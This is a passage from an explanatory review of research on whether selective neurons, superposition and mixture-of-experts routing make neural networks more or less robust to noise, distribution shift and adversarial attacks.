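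As with the cat and the dog, such mistakes are rare in training (one example in 400 if each feature is present 5% of the time). But if features 2 and 5 always appeared together in some new setting, the model would be wrong every time. This distribution shift causes errors because the features share dimensions, and a layer with a separate dimension for each feature would not make them.

Training makes these collisions rarer by fitting the overlaps to the data. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, the model tended to place features at right angles if they appeared together and opposite each other if they never did. This layout keeps collisions rare only as long as the same features keep appearing together. It could also mislead an overseer who tests the model on a narrow set of inputs, where the features in use may barely overlap and look easy to separate. Elhage and colleagues warn that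 claims about a model's safety need explanations that also hold on unfamiliar inputs.

A layer can avoid interference by storing fewer features, but then it loses information. Suppose a two-dimensional layer gives features 1 and 2 a dimension each and drops the other three because they hardly mattered in training. Changes to the dropped features no longer affect the layer. But if the right answer in a new setting depends on feature 3, later layers can't recover it, even with retraining, because the layer contains no information about it. The pentagon, which stores all five features, still reads feature 3 correctly when it appears alone.

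This supports the brittleness claim in a limited way. For a layer of fixed width, removing overlap protects the model against changes to irrelevant features but makes it more vulnerable to changes in *which* features are relevant. Elhage and colleagues could easily remove superposition from their toy models by penalizing activity in the layer, which amounts to dropping features below some level of importance. They expect that language models would lose a lot this way, because these models store facts about people mentioned far less than once in a million tokens. Such rare facts would probably be lost first, and losing them would barely lower average accuracy. A wider layer avoids the problem, since five features in five dimensions don't need to overlap, but it needs more computation.

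These predictions assume that the features are known, as they are in the toy model, where the researchers defined them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that superposition can't be measured exactly in real models because their features aren't known. The pentagon calculation also lets an attacker change each feature separately, while a real attacker changes pixels or words, which may affect many features at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability in its experiments but doesn't show that it is necessary, so other things may also make networks vulnerable. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves how networks handle unfamiliar inputs.

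## Experiments that raise or lower the selectivity of neurons

Researchers can change how specialized the parts of a toy model are and leave everything else alone, but this is harder in a trained network. Ablation can't do it, because it removes neurons from a network that has already learned to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead rewarded or penalized specialization during training. They then used the same method to test how well more and less specialized networks handle damaged and manipulated images. Their experiments are still the most direct causal test of the brittleness claim, although the networks are tiny by today's standards.

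### A dial for class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos worked with convolutional networks, a standard design for recognizing images. A unit in such a network is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so they averaged its response over all positions. They then calculated its average response to each class of image and combined these averages into a selectivity index:

*SI* = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

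Here μ_max is the unit's average response to the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average response to all the other classes. The index ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. If a unit's average response is 0.9 to cats and 0.3 to everything else, its index is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5.

To control the index, Leavitt and Morcos added a second term to the classification error that training lowers:

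loss = classification error − α × (average *SI*)

They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units didn't dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective because its units stand for the classes. When α is positive, the network can lower its loss by becoming more selective, and when α is negative, by becoming less selective. When α is zero, the network trains as usual. The size of α sets how much selectivity matters compared with getting the answer right.

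### Accuracy on ordinary images

The first experiments used undamaged images. Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 small training images each. They repeated every setting 20 times from different random starts.

The ordinary network had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.57% of test images correctly. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to a third of its ordinary level and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. In ResNet20, a small network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around two percentage points.

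Raising selectivity was much more harmful. Even the weakest reward lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the strongest cut it to about 25%. At a setting where accuracy had already dropped a lot, most units were still active on at least 80% of images. This suggests that the drop didn't happen because units became inactive on nearly all images, which is an easy way to get a high index.

Specialization doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes small models that became more monosemantic with no loss of performance when few features were present at once. Their training started from different values, such as a negative average bias, and so settled on a different solution. Changing the starting point avoids the trade-off between accuracy and the selectivity index that a reward for selectivity creates. Some of the harm in ResNet18 may therefore come from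 the reward rather than from selectivity itself.

### Corrupted images

*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested the same kind of networks on altered images. Leavitt and Morcos again trained 20 copies of ResNet18 and ResNet20 at each setting, and added five copies of the larger ResNet50, trained on Tiny ImageNet. They trained the networks only on clean images, then measured corruption robustness on standard sets of images degraded in ways such as noise, distortion, and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five levels of severity.

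Lowering selectivity made the networks more robust to corrupted images. ResNet18's average accuracy on these images rose from 13.5% in the ordinary network to 17% with α at −2. Lower selectivity helped on all 15 types of corruption for ResNet18, on 14 of 15 for ResNet50, and on 14 of 19 for ResNet20.

The gain on corrupted images is too large to come mainly from better recognition of clean images, which usually improves accuracy on corrupted ones too. If accuracy on corrupted images had only kept pace with the best accuracy on clean ones, it would have risen from 13.5% to about 14%. An earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), divides each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, lower selectivity still helped on 12 of 15 types of corruption for ResNet18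 and on 15 of 19 for ResNet20.

The evidence that *raising* selectivity makes networks worse at handling corruption is weaker. ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images stayed about level until α reached 1, then fell. But its accuracy on clean images also fell, and the most selective networks kept a larger share of their clean-image accuracy when images were corrupted than the ordinary network did. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to a floor effect, since a network that already gets most clean images wrong has less accuracy to lose.

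Accuracy on corrupted images was also low in absolute terms. The less selective network classified 17% of them correctly and the ordinary one 13.5%, so neither was robust, though both did far better than the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes.

### Adversarial attacks

The result was the opposite for adversarial robustness. Leavitt and Morcos used two attacks in which the attacker has full access to the network's weights. The first calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts each pixel in the harmful direction, all at once. The second repeats this in many small steps, recalculating each time.

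Under strong attacks, more selective networks were more accurate in all three architectures. (One sentence in the results section states the reverse, but the abstract and the rest of the paper are consistent with this finding.) Under very weak attacks, less selective networks could still be more accurate because they were more accurate on clean images. The pattern was less regular for the two most selective versions of ResNet20, whose accuracy on clean images was already poor.

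An attack can fail because the network is robust, or because the attacker can't use the network's error to find a useful direction in which to change the image. To check, the researchers designed attacks against ordinary networks and tested the same altered images on the other networks. The highly selective networks still did better on strongly altered images, so the lack of a useful direction can't fully explain their advantage.

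The attacks may have been fairly mild, though. The repeated attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range, or about 0.063, but by only 0.0001 per step. Starting from the original image, it would need more than 600 steps to reach the limit. The analysis of how the attack changed the networks' internal activity used 40 steps. Many defences that work against weak attacks fail against stronger ones, so the advantage of selective networks might shrink under a stronger attack.

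Selectivity made no difference on a third test, which used "natural adversarial examples", unaltered photographs that other researchers had chosen because image classifiers get them wrong. Leavitt and Morcos tested ResNet18 and ResNet50 on 2,957 of them, from 74 classes, and accuracy was similar at every setting of α. This lack of effect is important because unusual real photographs are closer to what a deployed model encounters than artificial blur or a calculated attack.

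So in these results, higher selectivity goes with more brittleness to corrupted images but less to adversarial attacks, and the results for hard natural images don't support either conclusion. A developer who lowered selectivity to make a camera system more reliable in fog could make it easier to attack.

### Why the two effects might go in opposite directions

To explain the trade-off, Leavitt and Morcos looked at how the networks respond to small changes in an image. These changes moved the output further in less selective networks. Most units in those networks were also about equally sensitive to changes in most images, which makes the networks easier to attack. In highly selective networks, a unit's sensitivity could vary from image to image, and units in the same layer also differed in sensitivity.

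They also counted the independent directions needed to describe 95% of the variation in a layer's activity. Less selective networks needed more directions, at least in their early layers. In these networks, corruption and attacks both changed the activity in more directions, and attacks did so much more than corruption. The researchers suggest that attacks change activity in the directions that matter for the answer, while corruption mostly does not.

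A simple example, which isn't theirs, shows how spreading information across neurons could protect against random noise but not against an attacker. Suppose a network judges whether a picture shows a cat by averaging 100 neurons that all respond to cats. If noise shifts each neuron independently by about *d*, the shifts mostly cancel and the average moves by about *d*/10. An attacker who can push every neuron by *d* in the same direction moves the average by the full *d*. A single cat neuron would move by *d* in both cases, so averaging reduces the effect of noise about tenfold but doesn't reduce the effect of the attack. If each of the 100 neurons were also easier to push than the single neuron, the attack would move the average further than it would move the single neuron.

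But 100 highly specialized cat neurons would have the same protection from noise. The protection in the example comes from redundancy, which the experiments don't separate from low selectivity. The measurements also explain the results for attacks better than those for corruption. If a less selective network reacts more strongly to small changes, one might expect noise to hurt it more, and the researchers point out that its units are easier to disturb on average. They didn't change the number of directions while holding selectivity fixed, so this part of the account rests on a correlation.

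They also ran the experiment in reverse, making networks more robust by other means and then measuring selectivity. AugMix is a training method that mixes several randomly altered versions of each image and teaches the network to give the same answer for all of them. It improved robustness to image corruption and lowered selectivity. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, raised selectivity, and stronger attacks raised it further. This comparison excludes units that had stopped responding altogether, which have a selectivity index of zero and became more common as the attacks got stronger.

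Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity and robustness each causally affect the other. The evidence for this is weaker than for their main result, because AugMix and adversarial training change much else about a network besides its robustness. AugMix also lowered selectivity only about as much as setting α to −0.1 or −0.2, while the largest gain in corruption robustness came at −2, so AugMix probably improves robustness mostly by some means other than lowering selectivity.

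The trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption does not always hold. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier work in which some methods for resisting attacks also helped with corruption, partly because the networks relied less on very fine detail in the image. A developer can improve both, but apparently not by changing selectivity alone.

### How much the index says about readability

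These experiments test only whether specialized representations make models more brittle, not whether they make models easier to oversee. No one tried to read, monitor or edit the networks, and the selectivity index is a poor substitute for testing whether people can.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 could have one neuron that detects wheels and responds equally to cars and trucks, and another that responds equally to cats and trucks for no apparent reason. Both would have a selectivity index of 0.8, although only the wheel detector is easy to understand. A third neuron that detects fur and responds equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses would also be easy to understand, but its index would be only 0.5. A neuron that detected vertical edges equally often in every class would score zero. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge a related weakness, that a unit with a little information about many classes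 will get a low score.

A low average index could also hide specialized combinations of units, as in the networks that Saha and colleagues separated by rotation. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so specialization hadn't simply moved from single units into combinations. But in the last two convolutional layers, the best combinations were about equally selective at every setting, and someone who knew which combinations to look at might have found the classes just as easily.

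### Larger image models

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, applied the method to ResNet50 and the full ImageNet dataset in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and fell over the next few passes, except in the last group of layers. A very strong selectivity penalty (α = −20) on the earlier layers did lasting damage when applied from the start of training, but had little effect when it began after the first pass.

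At α = −1, the penalty had little effect on accuracy and did not produce the two-point gain that ResNet18 had shown on Tiny ImageNet. The results suggest that a large image classifier can lose much of its selectivity and still classify ordinary images about as accurately. Ranadive and colleagues did not test whether it would then handle foggy images better or adversarial attacks worse.

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect selective neurons to fail on unfamiliar images. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and grass appears equally often behind both. The network can learn to respond to grass even though grass doesn't help it tell them apart. If a neuron is active for cats and silent for dogs, cat pictures with grass strengthen its connection to grass. Dog pictures with grass would weaken that connection, but a neuron doesn't learn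 from pictures for which it is silent. The neuron ends up responding to both cats and grass, so it responds less to cats on snow.

They proved that this happens in a two-layer network under certain assumptions, but not if the neurons are linear, because then the two effects cancel. The trained network makes almost no errors on familiar backgrounds but many on changed ones. In larger networks, including a vision transformer, training made neurons more selective, and selectivity dropped on shifted images. This fits the theory, but they didn't vary selectivity to see whether less selective neurons pick up less of the background.

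*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the opposite. The researchers trained ResNet-18 without labels on 100 classes of ImageNet, either in the usual way or with a rule that no feature could be negative. The rule made features more monosemantic, judged by how many of the images that activate a feature come from the same class, a measure close to class selectivity. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features. Both versions classified about 67% of clean images correctly. The more monosemantic features did better on noisy images and under other distribution shifts, and their advantage grew with the noise.

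Their largest gain, from 34.4% to 48.1%, came when 90% of the classifier's training labels were wrong, which tests learning from bad data rather than brittleness as defined here. The results for noisy images do conflict with those of Leavitt and Morcos, possibly because the specialization was in different layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the features that the classifier reads directly, and Ranadive and colleagues found that selective units in the last group of layers stay important throughout training. Selectivity could therefore be useful in late layers but harmful in earlier ones. However, Leavitt and Morcos got similar results on clean images whether they applied their method to the first three layers or the last three. Another possible explanation is that the ban on negative values filters out some noise by itself, regardless of how it affects the meaning of the features.

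The adversarial result may not carry over to every kind of specialization either. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer neurons. Under attack, its accuracy fell from 38.3% with no penalty to 11.1% with the strongest one, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0% to 82.9%. This shows that concentrating a network's work in fewer neurons can make it easier to attack. It isn't a failed replication, because a network with few active neurons need not have selective ones.

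### Language models

No one appears to have repeated the robustness experiments on language models. The closest studies are about whether monosemantic neurons help or hurt ordinary performance, and their results conflict.

*Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, which each respond to one concept, and that suppressing these neurons might therefore improve a small model. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tried this while training Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They penalized the most extreme 2% of neuron responses in two middle layers, reasoning that a monosemantic neuron is usually quiet but responds strongly to its concept. Scores on three sets of questions were about 2% higher on average than with ordinary training.

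That gain is small, and the models had only a tenth of their usual training. On one of the three sets, a multiple-choice science test, every model scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. On another, the largest model improved from 79.1% to 81.5%, but randomly switching off neurons during training raised its score almost as much, to 81.3%.

The premise is also doubtful, because Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how monosemantic its neurons are. By one estimate, the two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than a smaller one. They argue for encouraging monosemanticity, and report that a penalty on correlated activity improved Llama models' training on human preferences. But the penalty doesn't specifically target single neurons, since the distributed animal code would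 also satisfy it.

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task can weaken its safety training, and *Beyond Interpretability* also includes an experiment on this problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat by training a small set of added weights, either in the usual way or with a rule that kept many of the added signals at zero. After training on film reviews, the model's average score for harmful answers rose from 4.83 to 7.90 with the usual method and fell to 3.53 with the sparse one, which also did slightly better at the task. After training on a second dataset, of general instructions, the scores were almost the same, at 6.12 with the usual method and 6.04 with the sparse one. The researchers measured how many of the added signals were zero, but not whether any neuron had become more specialized.

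## Experiments on feature overlap and adversarial attacks

Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with more selective neurons were harder to attack. But features can be separate without selective neurons, as in the distributed animal code. Other researchers have directly studied the overlap between features, called superposition. They started from the observation in Elhage and colleagues' toy model that an attacker can add up many small interference effects. If this is why real networks are easy to fool, reducing superposition should make a network both easier to read and harder to attack, with no trade-off for this kind of brittleness.

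### Changing the overlap in toy models

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis trained 30 small models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and rebuild them. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten, because a model stores more features when they are rarer. They then attacked each model by changing its inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's size, and compared the damage with that done to the model whose features were always present.

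Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one marked dip where the features sat in opposite pairs, like cat and dog in the two-neuron code. Each paired feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker may have fewer small effects to add up. Vulnerability therefore doesn't depend only on the total amount of overlap.

Making features rarer also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide some of the effect rather than create it, since an attack has fewer routes through the model when fewer features are active. A bigger limitation is that a model with 20 dimensions and no superposition has to ignore most of the 100 features, which accounts for some of its robustness.

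In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model needs every feature. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The model has to pass all this evidence through a narrow layer. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the right answer after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's answer but not the right answer.

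When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The next table gives the model's accuracy under attack as the researchers added classes.

| Classes per dimension | Layer with two dimensions | Layer with five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
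| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

Adding classes makes the task harder even without overlap, so overlap may not explain all of the drop in accuracy down each column. Comparing models with similar numbers of classes is more informative. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

The researchers could also predict what a successful attack would look like. They used the directions that the model had assigned to the classes to calculate the most damaging change, then compared it with the changes that a standard search method found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and a random change scores about 0.

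The same geometry explained when an attack on one model also worked on another. When the training data did little to favor one arrangement of features, separately trained models arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When strong correlations between features led the models to nearly the same arrangement, 98% carried over. This is a reason to be cautious about using one model to check another that learned from similar data, because the same input may fool both.

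### Overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer just before the output of several image classifiers, mostly vision transformers. If attacks exploit overlap, an attack that makes a classifier mistake a truck for a car should also change the scores of unrelated classes by amounts that depend on how their directions overlap. In one such attack, the score for "ship" rose and the score for "horse" fell, as predicted.

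The correlation between predicted and actual side effects on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues saw the same trend in two other kinds of network. The trend also appeared without a narrow layer when they reduced the number of dimensions the activity occupied by using stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

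Attacks do seem to use overlap where they can. But giving the classes more room did almost nothing to protect the vision transformers:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on clean images | Under attack | On corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The researchers present these figures as evidence that vulnerability isn't simply a result of low capacity, since accuracy under attack didn't rise along with accuracy on clean images. That is fair, but the figures also cast doubt on the idea that reducing overlap makes a classifier robust, because even with one dimension per class, the network got 86% of attacked images wrong. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, or the attacks may exploit something else. According to Stevinson and colleagues, attacks exploit whichever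 weakness needs the smallest change, so removing one weakness may just leave another to exploit.

### What adversarial training does to overlap

Researchers have also tested the reverse by making networks robust and then checking whether overlap changed. When Gorton and Lewis trained their toy models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, the models stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of models they examined closely, the robust model had about half as much overlap on average. The robust models were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest, so something else probably contributed to their robustness.

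To test real images, Gorton and Lewis used four versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three against attacks of increasing strength. To estimate superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activity and measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed it, reasoning that more superposition should make reconstruction harder. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks.

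Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of a way for this to happen without a fall in superposition, but a fall in the rank of the representations might explain it. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier work in which adversarial training lowered the rank of a network's representations, meaning that the activity varied in fewer directions. Such activity should be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, even if the features overlap as much as before.

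Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the network's last stage. The theory predicts an increase, because an attack has to disturb many overlapping features at once. But an autoencoder trained on normal images might need extra features to describe any unusual activity.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to estimate the number of features from an autoencoder's activity:

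*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the total activity that belongs to feature *i*. If four features have equal shares, *F* is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, *F* is only about 1.2, because the three small shares add little. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

By this measure, adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. It raised the number of features to as much as twice the ordinary level on two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. That increase disappeared in a version of the network a quarter as wide.

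Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as a defense against attacks, while networks without it drop some. This could be compatible with the ImageNet result, since a network that must distinguish 1,000 classes has less spare capacity than one that must distinguish ten. Adding features also need not increase overlap if the layer had unused dimensions. The feature counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute numbers.

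### Which causes which

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes an explanation for the cases in which overlap does fall. In this account, some features are useful on clean inputs but easy for an attacker to change. Adversarial training makes the network stop using them, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition.

Elimadi tested this in the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi made 30 randomly chosen features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and made the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

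The match is perfect partly because the set-up made weak features so easy to attack. The attack could change an input by a tenth of its average size, nearly all of which comes from the strong features. By a rough calculation from the published settings, that change was more than four times the highest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so it made sense for the model to ignore them all. Fragile features in real images are unlikely to be this easy to attack, or this easy to tell from the rest.

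Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the kept features did. This is hard to accept as stated, because the paper's formula compares the layer's neurons with each other rather than its features, and a dropped feature has almost no direction left that could interfere with others.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial training works at least partly by reducing overlap. If Elimadi is right, the network becomes robust because it stops relying on features that attackers can easily change, and the fall in overlap may be mostly a by-product. A developer who reduced overlap by widening a layer would then keep the fragile features and might gain very little robustness. That is roughly what happened when Stevinson and colleagues gave their image classifiers more room for features.

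None of this refutes the toy experiments in which more overlap led to more vulnerability, since both directions can be real. But finding that robust networks have less overlap doesn't establish that removing overlap would make a network robust, and no study here has tested this by changing overlap throughout a large classifier. The chain also can't hold for every network, because Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training added features to some.

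### Monosemantic features and noise

Attacks are the worst case, but most deployed models encounter ordinary noise far more often. The evidence on noise looks more favorable to cleaner features at first. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues tested monosemantic features not only from their rule against negative values but also from a sparse autoencoder attached to the otherwise unchanged ordinary network. The table gives the accuracy of simple classifiers on the same 100 ImageNet classes when some of the training labels were wrong.

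| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Rule against negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Learning was still possible with 90% of the labels wrong because the errors were spread evenly over the other 99 classes. The right label was about eleven times as common as any particular wrong one.

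Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network. With a tenth of the labelled images, applying the rule during fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the training images but raised it on new ones by 3.9 percentage points. With wrong labels, the gain reached 11.9 points. The rule therefore seems to help mainly by preventing the network from memorizing its training images.

Their toy experiment had 40 concepts and 20 dimensions. The overlapping version did better without noise because it stored more concepts. The version without overlap stored only 20, but it did better when 90% of the training labels were wrong or when the researchers added noise to the test inputs.

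Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. It concerns two concepts in one dimension, where the label depends on whether *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂. The monosemantic feature is *x*₁ and the overlapping one is *x*₁ − *x*₂. They prove that when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic feature scores better on their measure of how well a feature separates the two labels. But halving a feature doubles its score on that measure, so the measure can't fairly compare features with different ranges.

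A direct calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives a different answer. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive exactly when *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂, a classifier that thresholds this difference at zero is always right. With enough examples, it could learn this threshold at any noise rate below one half. A classifier that uses only *x*₁ can be right at most 77% of the time in this example. So the advantage of monosemantic features under label noise probably depends on having limited data, which fits the results on memorization.

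The gains may not extend to language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activity of Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline came from a front page. Probes that used autoencoder features did no better on average than ordinary methods when data was scarce or up to half the labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as text in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. The researchers tuned each ordinary method, and a well-tuned classifier may already avoid much of the memorization that monosemantic features prevent.

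### Why the results on ordinary noise disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that monosemantic features were more robust to noisy images, whereas Leavitt and Morcos improved accuracy on corrupted images by making neurons *less* selective. These results conflict only where both teams trained on clean data and then tested on degraded images. The gains that Zhang and colleagues found under label noise don't add to the conflict, because Leavitt and Morcos trained only on correct labels.

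The teams' two measures of specialization can also disagree. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes, and a neuron responds at 1.0 to cats and at 0.1 to everything else. Its selectivity index is 0.82. Zhang and colleagues' measure takes the images that activate a neuron and calculates the share that belong to the most common class. Every image activates this neuron, so it scores only 1%. A neuron that responds equally to two classes and is silent for the rest scores 0.98 and 50%. The measures can rank neurons in opposite orders, but this alone seems unlikely to reverse the effect of noise.

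Neither set of experiments measured overlap, which can fall along with specialization. In small networks, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout cut the number of features by up to half. They suggest that dropout forces a network to keep each feature in several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. It is only a guess, but penalizing selectivity might have a similar effect, in which case the sturdier networks in both sets of experiments could have had less overlap between features. Overlap between classes in the last layer seems to have little effect on how well a network handles corrupted images. In the networks of Stevinson and colleagues, accuracy on corrupted images stayed at 85% to 87% of accuracy on clean images, no matter how narrow the layer was.

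The most likely explanation is still that the teams changed different layers of the network. Leavitt and Morcos applied their penalty to every convolutional layer while training the whole network, which affects how noise in an image spreads from layer to layer. The autoencoder in *Beyond Interpretability* comes after the layers that process the image. A noisy image passes through the same layers with or without it, so any gain must come from cleaning up their output. The autoencoder keeps the 256 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, which should remove many small disturbances before they reach the classifier. The specialists in the regression model benefited in the same way by ignoring inputs that contained only noise.

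If this is right, the two results are compatible, and a network could spread information widely in its early layers and still have a sparse, readable set of features at the end. The benefit may then come from discarding weak signals rather than from each feature having one meaning. A researcher could test this by scrambling the features with a random rotation, keeping the 256 strongest as before, and checking whether the protection against noisy images remains.

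## Mixture-of-experts models under noise, unfamiliar inputs and wrong routing

In the regression model of Sun and colleagues, specialists perform better under noise than a generalist when the router picks the right specialist, but can perform worse when it doesn't. Experiments on trained mixture-of-experts models are relevant to both predictions, but most compare a routed model with a dense one without measuring how specialized the experts are. They therefore provide better evidence about the effects of routing than of specialization.

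### Noisy and unfamiliar images

Sun and colleagues compared two image classifiers on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise. Both are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. ViT-L/16 is large and dense, while V-MoE-B/16 is smaller and routed, with experts in some of its layers. The table gives accuracy at three of the benchmark's five noise levels.

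| Noise level | Dense model | Routed model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.33% | 84.82% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 80.65% | 82.35% | 1.70 |
| 3 | 74.19% | 77.91% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 46.57% | 59.65% | 13.08 |

The dense and routed models were almost equally accurate on clean images, but under the strongest noise the dense model's accuracy fell by 38 percentage points and the routed model's by 25. If specialization made models more brittle, the routed model's accuracy should have fallen more.

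Routing may not be the reason, though, because the models differ in other ways. The routed model received images of 384 by 384 pixels, which have about three times as many pixels as the dense model's 224 by 224 images. More of the noise would average out in the larger images if the researchers added it to each pixel at those sizes, but they don't say whether they did. The models also had different training recipes. Both recipes included altered images, which can affect robustness by themselves, as AugMix did in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments. Finally, the test covers only noise, the type of corruption that the theory is about, and a model that handles noise well may still do badly on foggy images.

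Sun and colleagues argue that the routed model's advantage can't come from greater capacity, because it uses only 114 million parameters at a time, while the dense model uses 307 million. But capacity depends on the total number of parameters, which they don't give for the routed model. Their own theory compares systems with equal totals.

An older study, *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021), controlled more of these differences. It compared routed and dense vision transformers of several sizes, all pretrained on the same photographs and fine-tuned on ImageNet, and averaged the results over at least five runs. It measured the probability the models gave to the right class on corrupted images, on photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

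The routed models did better under these shifts at the smaller sizes, but the advantage was less consistent at the larger ones. Part of the advantage may reflect better performance in general. In one mid-sized pair, the routed model used about a fifth more computation and got 16.8% of ordinary test images wrong, compared with 18.7% for the dense model. Routing didn't generally make these classifiers more brittle, but a 13-point advantage looks unusual.

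The results on confidence were mixed. In the same pair, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 3.3 percentage points for the routed model and 2.2 for the dense one. Yet routed models were better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones at every size but one. Allingham and colleagues suggest that routed models rank their uncertainty better but quantify it less accurately. A monitor that flags the least certain 5% of answers could therefore work better on a routed model than on a dense one, while a monitor that flags every answer below 90% confidence could work worse.

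They also tried combining specialists with spare copies by dividing the experts into groups, each with its own router and prediction, and averaging the predictions. With two groups, the confidence gap in the mid-sized model fell to between 1.3 and 1.8 points, depending on how many experts each group used. Averaged over the shifted test sets, the design beat the ordinary routed model at every size except the smallest, with the largest gain, about 8%, in the largest model. The spare copies helped because they did the same job in different ways, so the benefit shrank when the groups shared some of their experts and their predictions became more alike.

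*Domain generalization* means doing well on a kind of data that was missing from training, such as sketches when a model was trained only on photographs. According to Sun and colleagues, *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) suggests that routed models are naturally good at this because different experts can hold knowledge of different domains. If so, specialization would make a model less brittle on new kinds of data.

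### Noise inside a language model

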